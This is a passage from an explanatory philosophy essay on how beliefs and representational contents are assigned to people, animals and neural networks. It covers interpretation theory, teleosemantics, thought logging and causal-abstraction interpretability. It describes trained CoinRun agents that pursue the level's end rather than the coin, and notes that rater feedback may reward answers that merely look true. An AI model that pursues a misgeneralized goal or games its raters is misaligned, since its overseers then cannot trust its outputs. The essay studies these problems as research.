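| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Leave it behind | 0 | 12 | 0 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Stay at home | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

On interpretation A, Karl thinks rain is as likely as not. On B, he thinks rain is unlikely but cares much more about what happens if it comes. B multiplies every utility in rain by 2.5 and every utility in dry weather by 0.625. Because 0.2 × 2.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 are both 0.5, every option has the same expected utility on both interpretations. We can do the same with any new probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ that are above zero and add up to 1, by multiplying the utilities by *p*₁/*q*₁ and *p*₂/*q*₂.

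Interpretations A and B still predict the same choices when Karl gets new evidence. Suppose he hears a forecast that is twice as likely on rainy days as on dry ones. His probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on A, and from 1/5 to 1/3 on B. The umbrella now has an expected utility of 8 on A and 10 on B, and each of the other two options has 4 on A and 5 on B. B's expected utilities are all 1.25 times A's, so both interpretations predict that he will take the umbrella.

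Critics often describe Lewis's theory as if only Karl's actual evidence and behaviour mattered. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis by pointing out that his later work also covers what Karl would do after receiving other evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns, for example, even if he never meets one. Elliott is right that these dispositions matter, but they cannot separate A from B, and he does not claim that they settle everything. He divides Lewis's constraints into *principles of fit*, which connect contents to causes and effects, and *principles of humanity*, which favour some contents over others when several fit equally well.

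To choose between A and B, we need an assumption about Karl's desires or his beliefs. We might assume that $10 is worth the same to him in any weather. If he is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if it stays dry, he must think rain is as likely as not, which favours A. The statistician Leonard Savage built an assumption of this kind into his decision theory. But Karl's choices can't confirm it, because he would also be indifferent under B, where the money is worth four times as much to him in the rain.

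Alternatively, we might appeal to charity and interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe. If rain has followed half the mornings like this one that he has seen, his credence in rain ought to be 0.5. Lewis's principles of humanity also limit what people can want. According to Elliott, Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Such constraints may well be part of what we mean by belief and desire, but they go beyond use, because they depend on Karl's past evidence or on what it makes sense for a person to want.

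### Whether rival interpretations are like temperature scales

Davidson thought the indeterminacy left by his theory was harmless. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two readings don't conflict. He argued that rival interpretations likewise record the same facts about a speaker in different ways. He therefore rejected Quine's conclusion that there are no facts about meaning.

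The comparison with temperature scales fits the case of "Rome". We have a rule for converting one interpretation into the other, every sentence keeps its truth value, and confusion arises only if we switch schemes midway. But the comparison also implies that whether "Rome" refers to Rome or to a patch of sea depends on the scheme we choose and isn't a fact about the speaker, just as whether water freezes at 0 or 32 degrees depends on the scale we choose.

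The comparison with temperature scales fits the emeralds less well. A correct temperature reading stays correct when converted to another scale, but "That emerald is blue" is true on one interpretation and false on the other. If both interpretations record the same facts, those facts don't include whether the speaker has made a mistake.

Karl's umbrella raises a similar problem. Temperature scales all agree on the ratios between differences in temperature, so if one difference is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. A and B agree on how much each possible outcome counts in Karl's choices, which is its probability multiplied by its utility. If that were the only fact, it would be neither true nor false that Karl thinks rain is unlikely. But we also attribute beliefs to explain things other than choices, such as why Karl is surprised when it rains. Davidson's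 comparison shows that some indeterminacy is harmless, but not that it is harmless when rival interpretations disagree about what someone believes or whether the belief is true.

Elliott reports that Lewis made the same comparison in a letter. On this view, contents are like the numbers on a thermometer, labels we use to keep track of where a state stands among its causes and effects. Elliott compares the principles of humanity to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The comparison fits their role as tie-breakers, but a zero point is arbitrary, and Karl's past evidence about rain is not an arbitrary reason for saying what he believes. If these principles are part of what makes a state a belief, as Lewis thought, they do more than choose a scale.

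### Interpreting a machine whose workings we know

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applies interpretation to machines as well as people. We can often predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational agent that wants to win and has beliefs about the board. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. He accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a system's behavior equally well, and thinks that no deeper fact would then make one set the correct one.

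Like Quine and Davidson, Dennett relies mainly on behaviour. Chalmers proposes *computational interpretation*, which starts instead from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis said his problem was not a real-life task, since nobody could know everything about Karl. Chalmers points out that the problem is closer to a real-life task for AI systems, because researchers can know nearly all the computational facts and can run a system to see what it would do in other circumstances, such as when shown a clown.

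His practical goal is *thought logging*, a system that would list an AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A log could instead list only the attitudes that are active or most important. Tools that translate activations into text are a step towards thought logging.

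Such a log must distinguish attitudes as well as contents. If an active state represents a war, the log must record whether the system expects the war or is trying to bring it about. Access to the machinery helps a researcher tell these apart. Suppose a network contains one number that changes with evidence of rain and another that changes with how much is at stake. A researcher can intervene on each separately, whereas Karl's choices reveal only their combined effect. But the researcher still has to decide which value of the first number means a probability of 0.5. The natural test is whether rain follows about half the time when the number has that value. This test relies on information about the world and on the charitable assumption that the network's estimates are roughly right.

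Knowing all the computational facts would therefore give us the data in Lewis's problem, but not the principles for solving it. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of what gives states their contents. Lewis's principles came from common sense about persons, and networks may not be much like persons. Chalmers expects at least one principle to carry over, namely that a system with a goal tends to do what it believes will achieve it. He also suggests broadening the notions of belief and desire so that they need not imply a mind. In this broader sense, even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70.

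### Contents for which people have no words

The principle of charity favors interpretations that attribute beliefs like our own, which may be a mistake with AI. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. It identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease we haven't named, or it might fit none of our categories. Cappelen and Dever argue that even if a system produces English sentences, we can't assume the sentences mean what they would if we used them.

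A follower of Quine or Davidson might reply that the best interpretation will always give us some translation. Cappelen and Dever offer two reasons to doubt this. First, we may recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently but have no category of our own that matches how it sorts them. Second, radical interpretation works by attributing beliefs, desires or rational action, which some AI systems may not have.

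The first difficulty affects translation more than interpretation. A translator needs a matching sentence, but an interpreter of Lewis's kind assigns truth conditions, which can be definite even if no existing sentence expresses them. Chalmers allows for such contents and suggests that a thought log might need new notation to record them. So the best interpretation of a system could assign contents for which people have no words. But principles of humanity might count against that interpretation, because they favour contents that make sense to us.

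We could easily invent a word, "gloobish", and define it as "has whatever feature the system is detecting when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever point out that this would let us talk about the feature without understanding it. They would prefer the word to take on the meaning of the system's own signal, as happens when people learn a term from an expert, but it is unclear whether people can defer to a machine in this way. Until they can, people might describe the system's state using the nearest familiar contents, such as "disease" or "environmental hazard", each of which would fit only some of what the system does. This could easily look like indeterminacy, even if the state had a single definite content.

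## Content from causes and functions

If a state can have a definite content that nobody has a word for, something other than an interpreter's choice of words must give it that content. One candidate is whatever in the world causes the state. Causal theories of content start from this idea, and many also appeal to the history that explains why the system has such a state.

### Dogs, horses and retinas

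Perceptual systems resemble measuring instruments. In an example from Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), a thermometer whose column stands at 3.5 centimetres carries the information that the air is at 10°C, whether or not anyone reads it. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this relation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a state R carries the information that C only if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1.

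Suppose that a state D in someone's brain has occurred 100 times, 97 times because of a dog and three times because of a horse on a dark night. We would like to say that D means "dog" and that the three horse cases were mistakes. But the probability of a dog given D is only 0.97, short of the required 1, so D does not carry the information that a dog is present. It does carry the information that a dog *or a horse* is present, since that probability is 1, and if this is what D means, D was right every time. This is the same disjunction problem that Joan's fox raised for the crude causal theory. Lowering the required probability to 0.95 would admit "dog" but would not exclude "dog or horse", because a disjunction is never less probable than one of its parts.

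Dretske tried to exclude the horses by considering only suitable conditions, such as good light. But which conditions are suitable depends on what the state represents. Ryder points out that we need good light to recognise a tuba but darkness to recognise a star. If we have to know what a state represents before we can choose the conditions, they can't explain why it represents that.

Dretske also suggested that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only dogs produce D. If a horse produces D later, that is an error. Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a horse seen on a dark night during the lessons would have produced D too, so the learner seems to have acquired a state for dogs or horses. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" doesn't help, because the theory is supposed to explain content without relying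 on anyone's intentions.

The other difficulty is the *distance problem*. A dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to D, so a theory must explain why D represents the dog and not the light or the pattern. A car's fuel gauge raises the same problem, since its needle depends on the current in a wire as well as on the fuel in the tank. Choosing whatever correlates best with the state tends to give the wrong answer. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, observes that a state which correlates roughly with predators may correlate more tightly with a certain shadow on the retina. But if the state represents the shadow, it is correct even when a harmless branch casts the shadow.

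Dretske's answer was that an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If it can learn to recognise dogs by their barks, smell or tracks, there is no fixed list of sensations for D to represent. This may help with concepts people learn, but it doesn't cover innate perceptual systems that have only one way of detecting something. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium that dies in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside it point to magnetic north, which in its home waters also means downward, away from the oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacterium can draw it up into the water that kills it. If the magnets represent where oxygen-free water is, they were wrong, but if they represent the local direction of magnetic north, they were accurate.

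### Errors that depend on successes

Fodor proposed a different way to separate mistakes from correct uses. Horses cause D only because they can look like dogs, and dogs cause D. If dogs stopped causing D, horses would stop too. But if better eyesight stopped horses from causing D, dogs would still cause it. Errors depend on correct uses, and correct uses do not depend on errors. As *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the theory, a state R means X if:

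- it is a law that Xs cause R;
- whenever something else causes R, its doing so depends on the law that Xs cause R, and that law does not depend on it in return;
- this dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of which link came earlier.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate because food did so before, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

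Fodor called the relation *asymmetric dependence*. The main objection is that he never explained why it should hold. D is a physical event in the brain, and many things could cause it without dogs being involved, such as an electrode or a blow to the head. Fodor replied that his conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so the theory doesn't apply to such cases. But nearly every brain state can be caused in some such way, in which case the theory may apply to nothing. The dependence is more plausible for horses, but the obvious explanation is that we *mistake* horses for dogs, which assumes that D already means "dog". Shea also suspects that content explains the dependence, not the other way round.

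Even if the asymmetric dependence holds, it may select the wrong content. Suppose dogs cause D only by way of one pattern on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing D while the pattern still would. The link from dogs to D therefore depends asymmetrically on the link from the pattern to D, and the theory implies that D means the pattern, not dogs. Fodor replies, much as Dretske does, that dogs can cause a belief by endlessly many routes, and an endless list of routes can't be part of a law. Ryder notes that this reply doesn't work for simple perceptual states, though a defender could accept that those states represent patterns on the retina.

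### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and so explains why hearts exist today. A heart that has stopped pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. According to *teleosemantics*, the content of a representational state likewise depends on what the state, or the mechanisms that make and use it, were selected to do. A state can therefore misrepresent, just as a heart can fail to pump, and no designer has to specify what the state is for.

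Ruth Millikan's version starts from the mechanism that uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. Honeybees returning from a source of nectar perform a dance, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that match it. In an example from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018), two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. On Millikan's theory, the dance's content is that there is nectar at that location, because nectar being there explains how such flights fed earlier colonies. The dance is wrong if there is no nectar there.

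This deals with the distance problem, since light and retinal patterns don't nourish an animal. It also explains how a signal can be wrong much of the time. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that the behavior persisted because diving helped beavers when the danger was real.

Karen Neander's version starts from the mechanism that *produces* the state. She asks which features of the world selection favoured this mechanism for responding to. Her solution to the distance problem uses an asymmetry like Fodor's, but explains it by selection. Selection favoured responding to light from an object as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse.

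### The frog's fly detector

Philosophers have tested these theories for decades on the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Some state in its visual system sets off the tongue. There are at least three candidates for what the state represents, and they disagree about when the frog has made a mistake:

| What sets off the tongue | "Food" | "Fly" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
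|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Correct | Error | Correct |
| A lead pellet on a thread | Error | Error | Correct |
| A scientist's hand | Error | Error | Error |

On Millikan's theory, the content is "food", because snapping helped the frog's ancestors by getting them food. On Neander's, it is "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. The last row matters for Neander because critics worried that on her view the frog could never be wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, and even their own limbs.

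Millikan's and Neander's theories each face a difficulty. Paul Pietroski imagined the *kimu*, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them in this way. On Millikan's theory the state means roughly "no snorf here", although a kimu would run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, "red", but it covers only sensory states. It can't explain thoughts about tomorrow, for instance, because tomorrow hasn't caused them.

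Fodor thought selection could not settle what the frog represents. Suppose that in the frog's pond, all and only the flies are small, dark moving things. Then snapping at flies was adaptive exactly when snapping at small, dark moving things was, and we can describe the function either way. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because two properties that always occur together can still have different effects. The frog snapped at the flies because they were dark and moving, and eating them kept it alive because they were nutritious.

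But a harder version of the problem remains, because selection favours a whole chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them climb to richer summer pasture and so improved their health. All of these effects explain why the trait spread, so no single one is *the* function. In the frog, the chain runs from a dark speck to a snap to a meal. Neander takes the content from the start of the chain and Millikan from the end, even though they can agree on every fact about frog evolution. They disagree about the rule for deriving content from that history, and we can't use the history to decide which rule is right.

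Some philosophers combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", and Manolo Martínez proposes the natural kind that explains why the features occur together, roughly "fly". Others accept the indeterminacy. Karl Bergman argues that it is mild, closer to vagueness than to radical indeterminacy, and that it needn't extend to human beliefs. I find this the most reasonable position on frogs, because a frog responds to flies, beetles and pellets in the same way, and nothing it does depends on telling them apart.

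Quine's undetached parts also raise a question for these theories. When Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, invited other philosophers to defend or reject the theories on a blog, Egan replied that causes and functions attach to undetached cow parts just as well as to cows. Ryder answered that the most natural explanation of why selection favoured a visual tracking system mentions objects, much as physicists say that protons, not undetached parts of protons, attract electrons. This applies Lewis's appeal to natural properties to explanations. Ryder added that anyone who rejects it is disputing objective explanation in general, and that teleosemantics need not settle that dispute. That seems fair, but it means that selection history narrows the candidates only given a further assumption about which explanations are best.

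### A creature with no past

Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out, greets Davidson's friends and discusses philosophy. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that nothing in its head has a function and none of its states represents anything, a conclusion many people find incredible.

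Millikan replies that representation is a historical kind, like being someone's offspring. An exact duplicate of a woman's daughter would not be her daughter. Shea thinks we still need a reason why representation should be a historical kind, because we could predict what Swampman will do by attributing beliefs to it.

Shea's own answer starts from the idea that contents are meant to explain how a system behaves successfully. When Swampman first appears, none of its behaviour counts as success or failure, so there is nothing yet for contents to explain. This changes as soon as it starts to act, because some of its behaviour will keep it alive, and feedback will strengthen some habits and weaken others. Shea adapts a case from Dretske in which an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because a peanut then appears there. The light's correlation with the peanut explains why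 the habit lasted, and that is enough to give the new internal state a content without any evolution.

Shea's full theory has three parts. First, the system must produce some outcome *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Second, something must have *stabilised* that outcome: natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design. Third, the system's internal states must stand in relations to the world, such as correlations, that help explain how it achieves the outcome. Those relations give the states their contents. Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to find a separate consumer, which is an advantage in brains, where feedback loops and shortcuts make it hard to say which part consumes what.

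The drawback is that Swampman's first remark has no meaning, while the same remark made after enough practice has one. Others avoid this by leaving history out. Bence Nanay, for example, says roughly that a trait's function is to do whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Scientific practice gives this some support, since neuroscientists freely posit representations without mentioning evolutionary history, as the philosopher Rosa Cao remarks. But they could be taking this history for granted, because every animal they study has one.

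### Training as a selecting process

Most neural networks have a history of feedback, though none evolved biologically. During training, a program computes a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over many examples preserves what works. Unlike natural selection, training changes a single network rather than a population that reproduces. But Justin Garson argues that selection needs only some items to last longer than others, without copying, and Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions whether or not it is selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* accordingly treats Shea's reply to Swampman as a way for language models to have contents without having evolved.

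In a neural-network version of Swampman, a random-number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained image classifier. The two networks perform identically on every test, but on a historical theory, only the trained network's states represent anything. If such a theory is right, we could know every number in a network without knowing what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

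The functions that training creates depend on what the feedback responds to. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) contrasts two stages in the training of a language model. In pre-training, the loss compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next in a text. It does not penalise a false continuation that matches the text, so this stage stabilises probable continuations. Later fine-tuning tends to count against false or incoherent answers *because* they are false or incoherent, which is a better basis for contents that concern the world. But human raters can only mark down the faults they notice, so their feedback may not distinguish true answers from answers that look true to them, much as the frog's case does not distinguish food from dark specks.

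### The agent and the coin

The clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the networks still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

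An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline for comparison. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the agent got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

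An internal state that drives the agent to the right could represent that the coin is to the right or that the end of the level is. On Millikan's theory, its content depends on the condition that made the agent's runs succeed in training, which was the presence of a coin. So the state means "coin to the right", and in the new levels it is often false. On Neander's theory, its content depends on what training shaped the state to respond to. If the state is the same with or without a coin on the screen, it was never a response to coins, and moving the coin does not make it false. Moving the coin is therefore evidence about the state's content on Neander's theory, while on Millikan's it shows only that a state with that content has become unreliable.

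A second game could pay 10 points for reaching the far right and treat the coin as decoration. As long as the coin always lies at the far right, both games show the same pictures and pay the same rewards. Two networks, one trained on each game, that start from the same weights and use the same random choices would therefore change identically at every step and end up identical. The networks were rewarded under different rules, but the difference has no effect on their weights. If the rule nevertheless fixes the content, two networks whose weights match throughout training can represent different things.

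Researchers can't rerun the evolution of frogs in an environment that separates flies from dark specks, but they can retrain an agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it when it wasn't at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. After such training, "coin" and "far right" no longer explain the agent's success equally well.

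Other pairs of properties will still have occurred together throughout training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so this bias came from something else, such as the network's design or the way it learns. Different parts of one agent can also have different biases. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin agent's *actor*, which chooses moves, had learned to move right, while its *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming, had learned to assign high value to a particular kind of location.

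Behaviour also does not solve Karl's problem, because different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. The agent might want to reach the far right, or it might want the coin and believe that the coin is always at the far right. Running past a visible coin seems to count against the second description, but only if the agent can recognise a coin, and its training gave it no reason to learn to do so.

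## Whether any network can be read as running any algorithm

The coin agent would be easier to interpret if we knew what algorithm it ran. If one part of the network computed the coin's location and another part turned the result into moves, the first part's state would be a good candidate for a belief about the coin. Cummins's theory and conceptual-role semantics both use a state's role in the computation to assign its content, so on either theory content is only as determinate as the computation. If a system runs every algorithm under some description, a state's role in "the" computation can't determine what the state represents.

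### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. A simple one has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every such automaton. Chalmers sets out and answers this argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

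Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Gravity and radiation from its changing surroundings constantly affect it, so its complete physical state is never exactly the same twice. Let *s*₁ be the set of complete states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. Now define two broader states:

- *a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇
- *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

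The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock has run the automaton. For any other automaton of this kind, we can write down its sequence of states and group the rock's minutes to match.

Searle made a similar claim in less detail. He said the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern among its molecules had the program's structure. If Putnam and Searle are right, knowing that a brain runs a certain program tells us almost nothing about the brain.

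Chalmers objects that Putnam considered only what the rock actually did. He doesn't rely on the objection that *a* is not a natural state because it groups conditions that have nothing in common. He doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could support that objection.

### What the system would have done

The rock implements the automaton only if it *would* go from *a* to *b* whenever it was in *a*. But if a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Most automata also have states that don't come up on a given run. If C is such a state and the rule says that C leads to D, Putnam's recipe matches no physical state to C, so nothing makes it true that the rock would have gone from C to D.

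Chalmers found that adding two parts to the object meets both objections. One is a *clock*, which moves reliably through a series of states, and the other is a *dial*, which stays wherever someone sets it. In state [*i*, *j*], the clock is at *i* and the dial at *j*. With the dial at 1, the object passes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, and we match these to A, B, A. We match [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to D, and continue from there. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never happen, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concluded that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

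An automaton that receives inputs has more structure, because the same state can lead to different states depending on the input. But an object can implement such an automaton if it has an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every sequence of inputs, as a camera that recorded everything would. We can tell from the object's state which inputs it has received, work out which state those inputs would put the automaton in, and map the object's state to that one. Chalmers compares two machines that always output 0. One does nothing else, while the other first calculates whether its input is a prime number. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first machine, it implements the second, although it never tests whether anything is prime.

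Chalmers's solution was to require states with parts. A state of a *combinatorial state automaton* is a list [*S*¹, …, *S*ⁿ], and the rules determine each item's next value from the previous list and the inputs. An object implements the automaton only if each item corresponds to a separate region of the object and the regions follow the rules for every combination of values. Twenty items with two values each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The earlier definition required only that some physical state correspond to each combination. The new one requires 20 regions that can vary independently and that affect one another correctly in every combination, and a rock with a camera and a dial has no such regions.

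Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements an automaton's *trace*, the sequence of states in one run. Chalmers would agree that the rock has the trace. He also mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Cutting a connection that happens to be idle changes what the system would have done, but it seems odd that this could change its conscious experience. The requirement that unrealised possibilities matter is easier to defend for content than for consciousness. A state's use includes what it would lead to, as we saw with Block's arrow. A videotape of someone's life repeats the sequence of events without responding to anything.

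Another option is to accept that everything computes everything but deny that this makes claims about computation trivial. Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that such claims are always relative to a way of regarding the system, which the context supplies, and that they can easily be false once it is fixed. This works well for a calculator, because we can use its circuit diagram to decide how to regard it. A trained network comes with no such diagram, and researchers disagree about how to regard it.

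### Two comparisons feeding a third

*Causal abstraction* makes Chalmers's idea precise enough to test on a network. It treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, each with a rule for computing it from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

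τ(the network's run under *i*) = the algorithm's run under ω(*i*).

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable its own group of units.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, based on a task that psychologists set for children and chimpanzees. The child sees two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A natural algorithm makes three comparisons. *B*₁ records whether the shapes match, *B*₂ records whether the faces match, and *C* records whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same.

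Their network has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output. Let each shape and each face be 0 or 1. Every unit replaces a negative total with zero, and each column below lists the weights into one unit:

```
W₁ =  1  −1   0   0      W₂ =  1  −1   1   0      W₃ =   1
     −1   1   0   0            1  −1   1   0             1
      0   0   1  −1           −1   1   0   1         −0.99
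      0   0  −1   1           −1   1   0   1         −0.99
```

The first two units in the first row compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Their sum, *p*, is 0 if the shapes match and 1 if they differ. The other two units do the same for the faces, and their sum is *q*. The second row computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*, and the output unit's total is |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*).

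| Shapes | Faces | *p*, *q* | Second row | Total | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Differ | Match | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Match | Differ | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Differ | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

An output of zero means "yes". (The last two weights have to be negative. With +0.99, the bottom row would give 1.98, and the answer would be wrong.)

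To show that the network implements the algorithm, we assign *B*₁ to the first two units of the first row, *B*₂ to the other two, and *C* to the output. We then test the assignment with *interchange interventions*, in which we run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input and copy some activations from the source run into the base run. Suppose everything matches in the base input, so the answer is "yes", but the shapes differ in the source input. Copying the first two units changes the first row to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output to 0.01, so the answer becomes "no". Setting *B*₁ to "differ" in the algorithm also changes its answer to "no". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm, and here it is 100%.

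If the inputs stand for shapes and faces, we can say that the last two units of the first row together represent whether the faces match. But suppose a different circuit solves the same task. *D*₁ records whether the shapes match, *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. Nothing in this circuit seems to compare the faces. Yet the faces match exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree, so we can treat "*D*₁ and *D*₂ agree" as the variable *B*₂. Described this way, the circuit also implements the three-comparison algorithm. The corresponding interventions are odd, though. To set *B*₁ to "differ", we have to fix *D*₁ at that value and also rewire *D*₂ to compute whether the faces differ. Whether the circuit represents a match between the faces depends on whether we allow redescriptions like this.

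### Alignment maps

Researchers can't study trained networks without some redescription, because variables seldom have dedicated units. In the cat-and-dog network from the first section, the two units hold *c* + *d* and *c* − *d*. If we copy only the first unit's activation from a run on a photograph of a cat into a run on one with no animals, the output is 0.5, which is neither answer. If we first rewrite the activations as (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2, we recover *c* and *d* and can copy *c* alone.

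An *alignment map*, φ, is an invertible function that turns a layer's activation vector into the same number of new coordinates. To intervene on a variable, we apply φ, copy the coordinates assigned to that variable, apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, and let the network continue running. Researchers usually find φ by *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts φ step by step until the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's.

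Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the same/different task and couldn't find groups of units that matched the three-comparison algorithm, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal a match. Rotations suit the *linear representation hypothesis* that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as directions and planes. Most research on causal abstraction has assumed this hypothesis, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

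### The theorem and its proof

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm is then an abstraction of every network, under interventions that copy values the network reaches from some input, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
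- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the networks behind language models, when their weights are random.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer with no tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
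- The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers are the same as the algorithm's.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem implies only that a network implements every algorithm that gives the network's own answers and is small enough to fit. It does not imply that a calculator plays chess. Putnam similarly argued that a system implements an automaton with inputs if it has the right inputs and outputs. The new result is stronger because it covers algorithms with several variables and gets the counterfactuals right.

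We can illustrate the proof with a layer where the algorithm has one variable, such as *B*₁. Only countably many activation vectors occur at this layer, even counting those that result from interventions in earlier layers. Because there are uncountably many real numbers, we can choose φ so that *each* new coordinate, taken alone, has a different value for each of these vectors. The value of any one coordinate then identifies the input and any earlier interventions that produced it. We assign the first coordinate to *B*₁ and read it with a list that records, for each value, whether the input had matching shapes.

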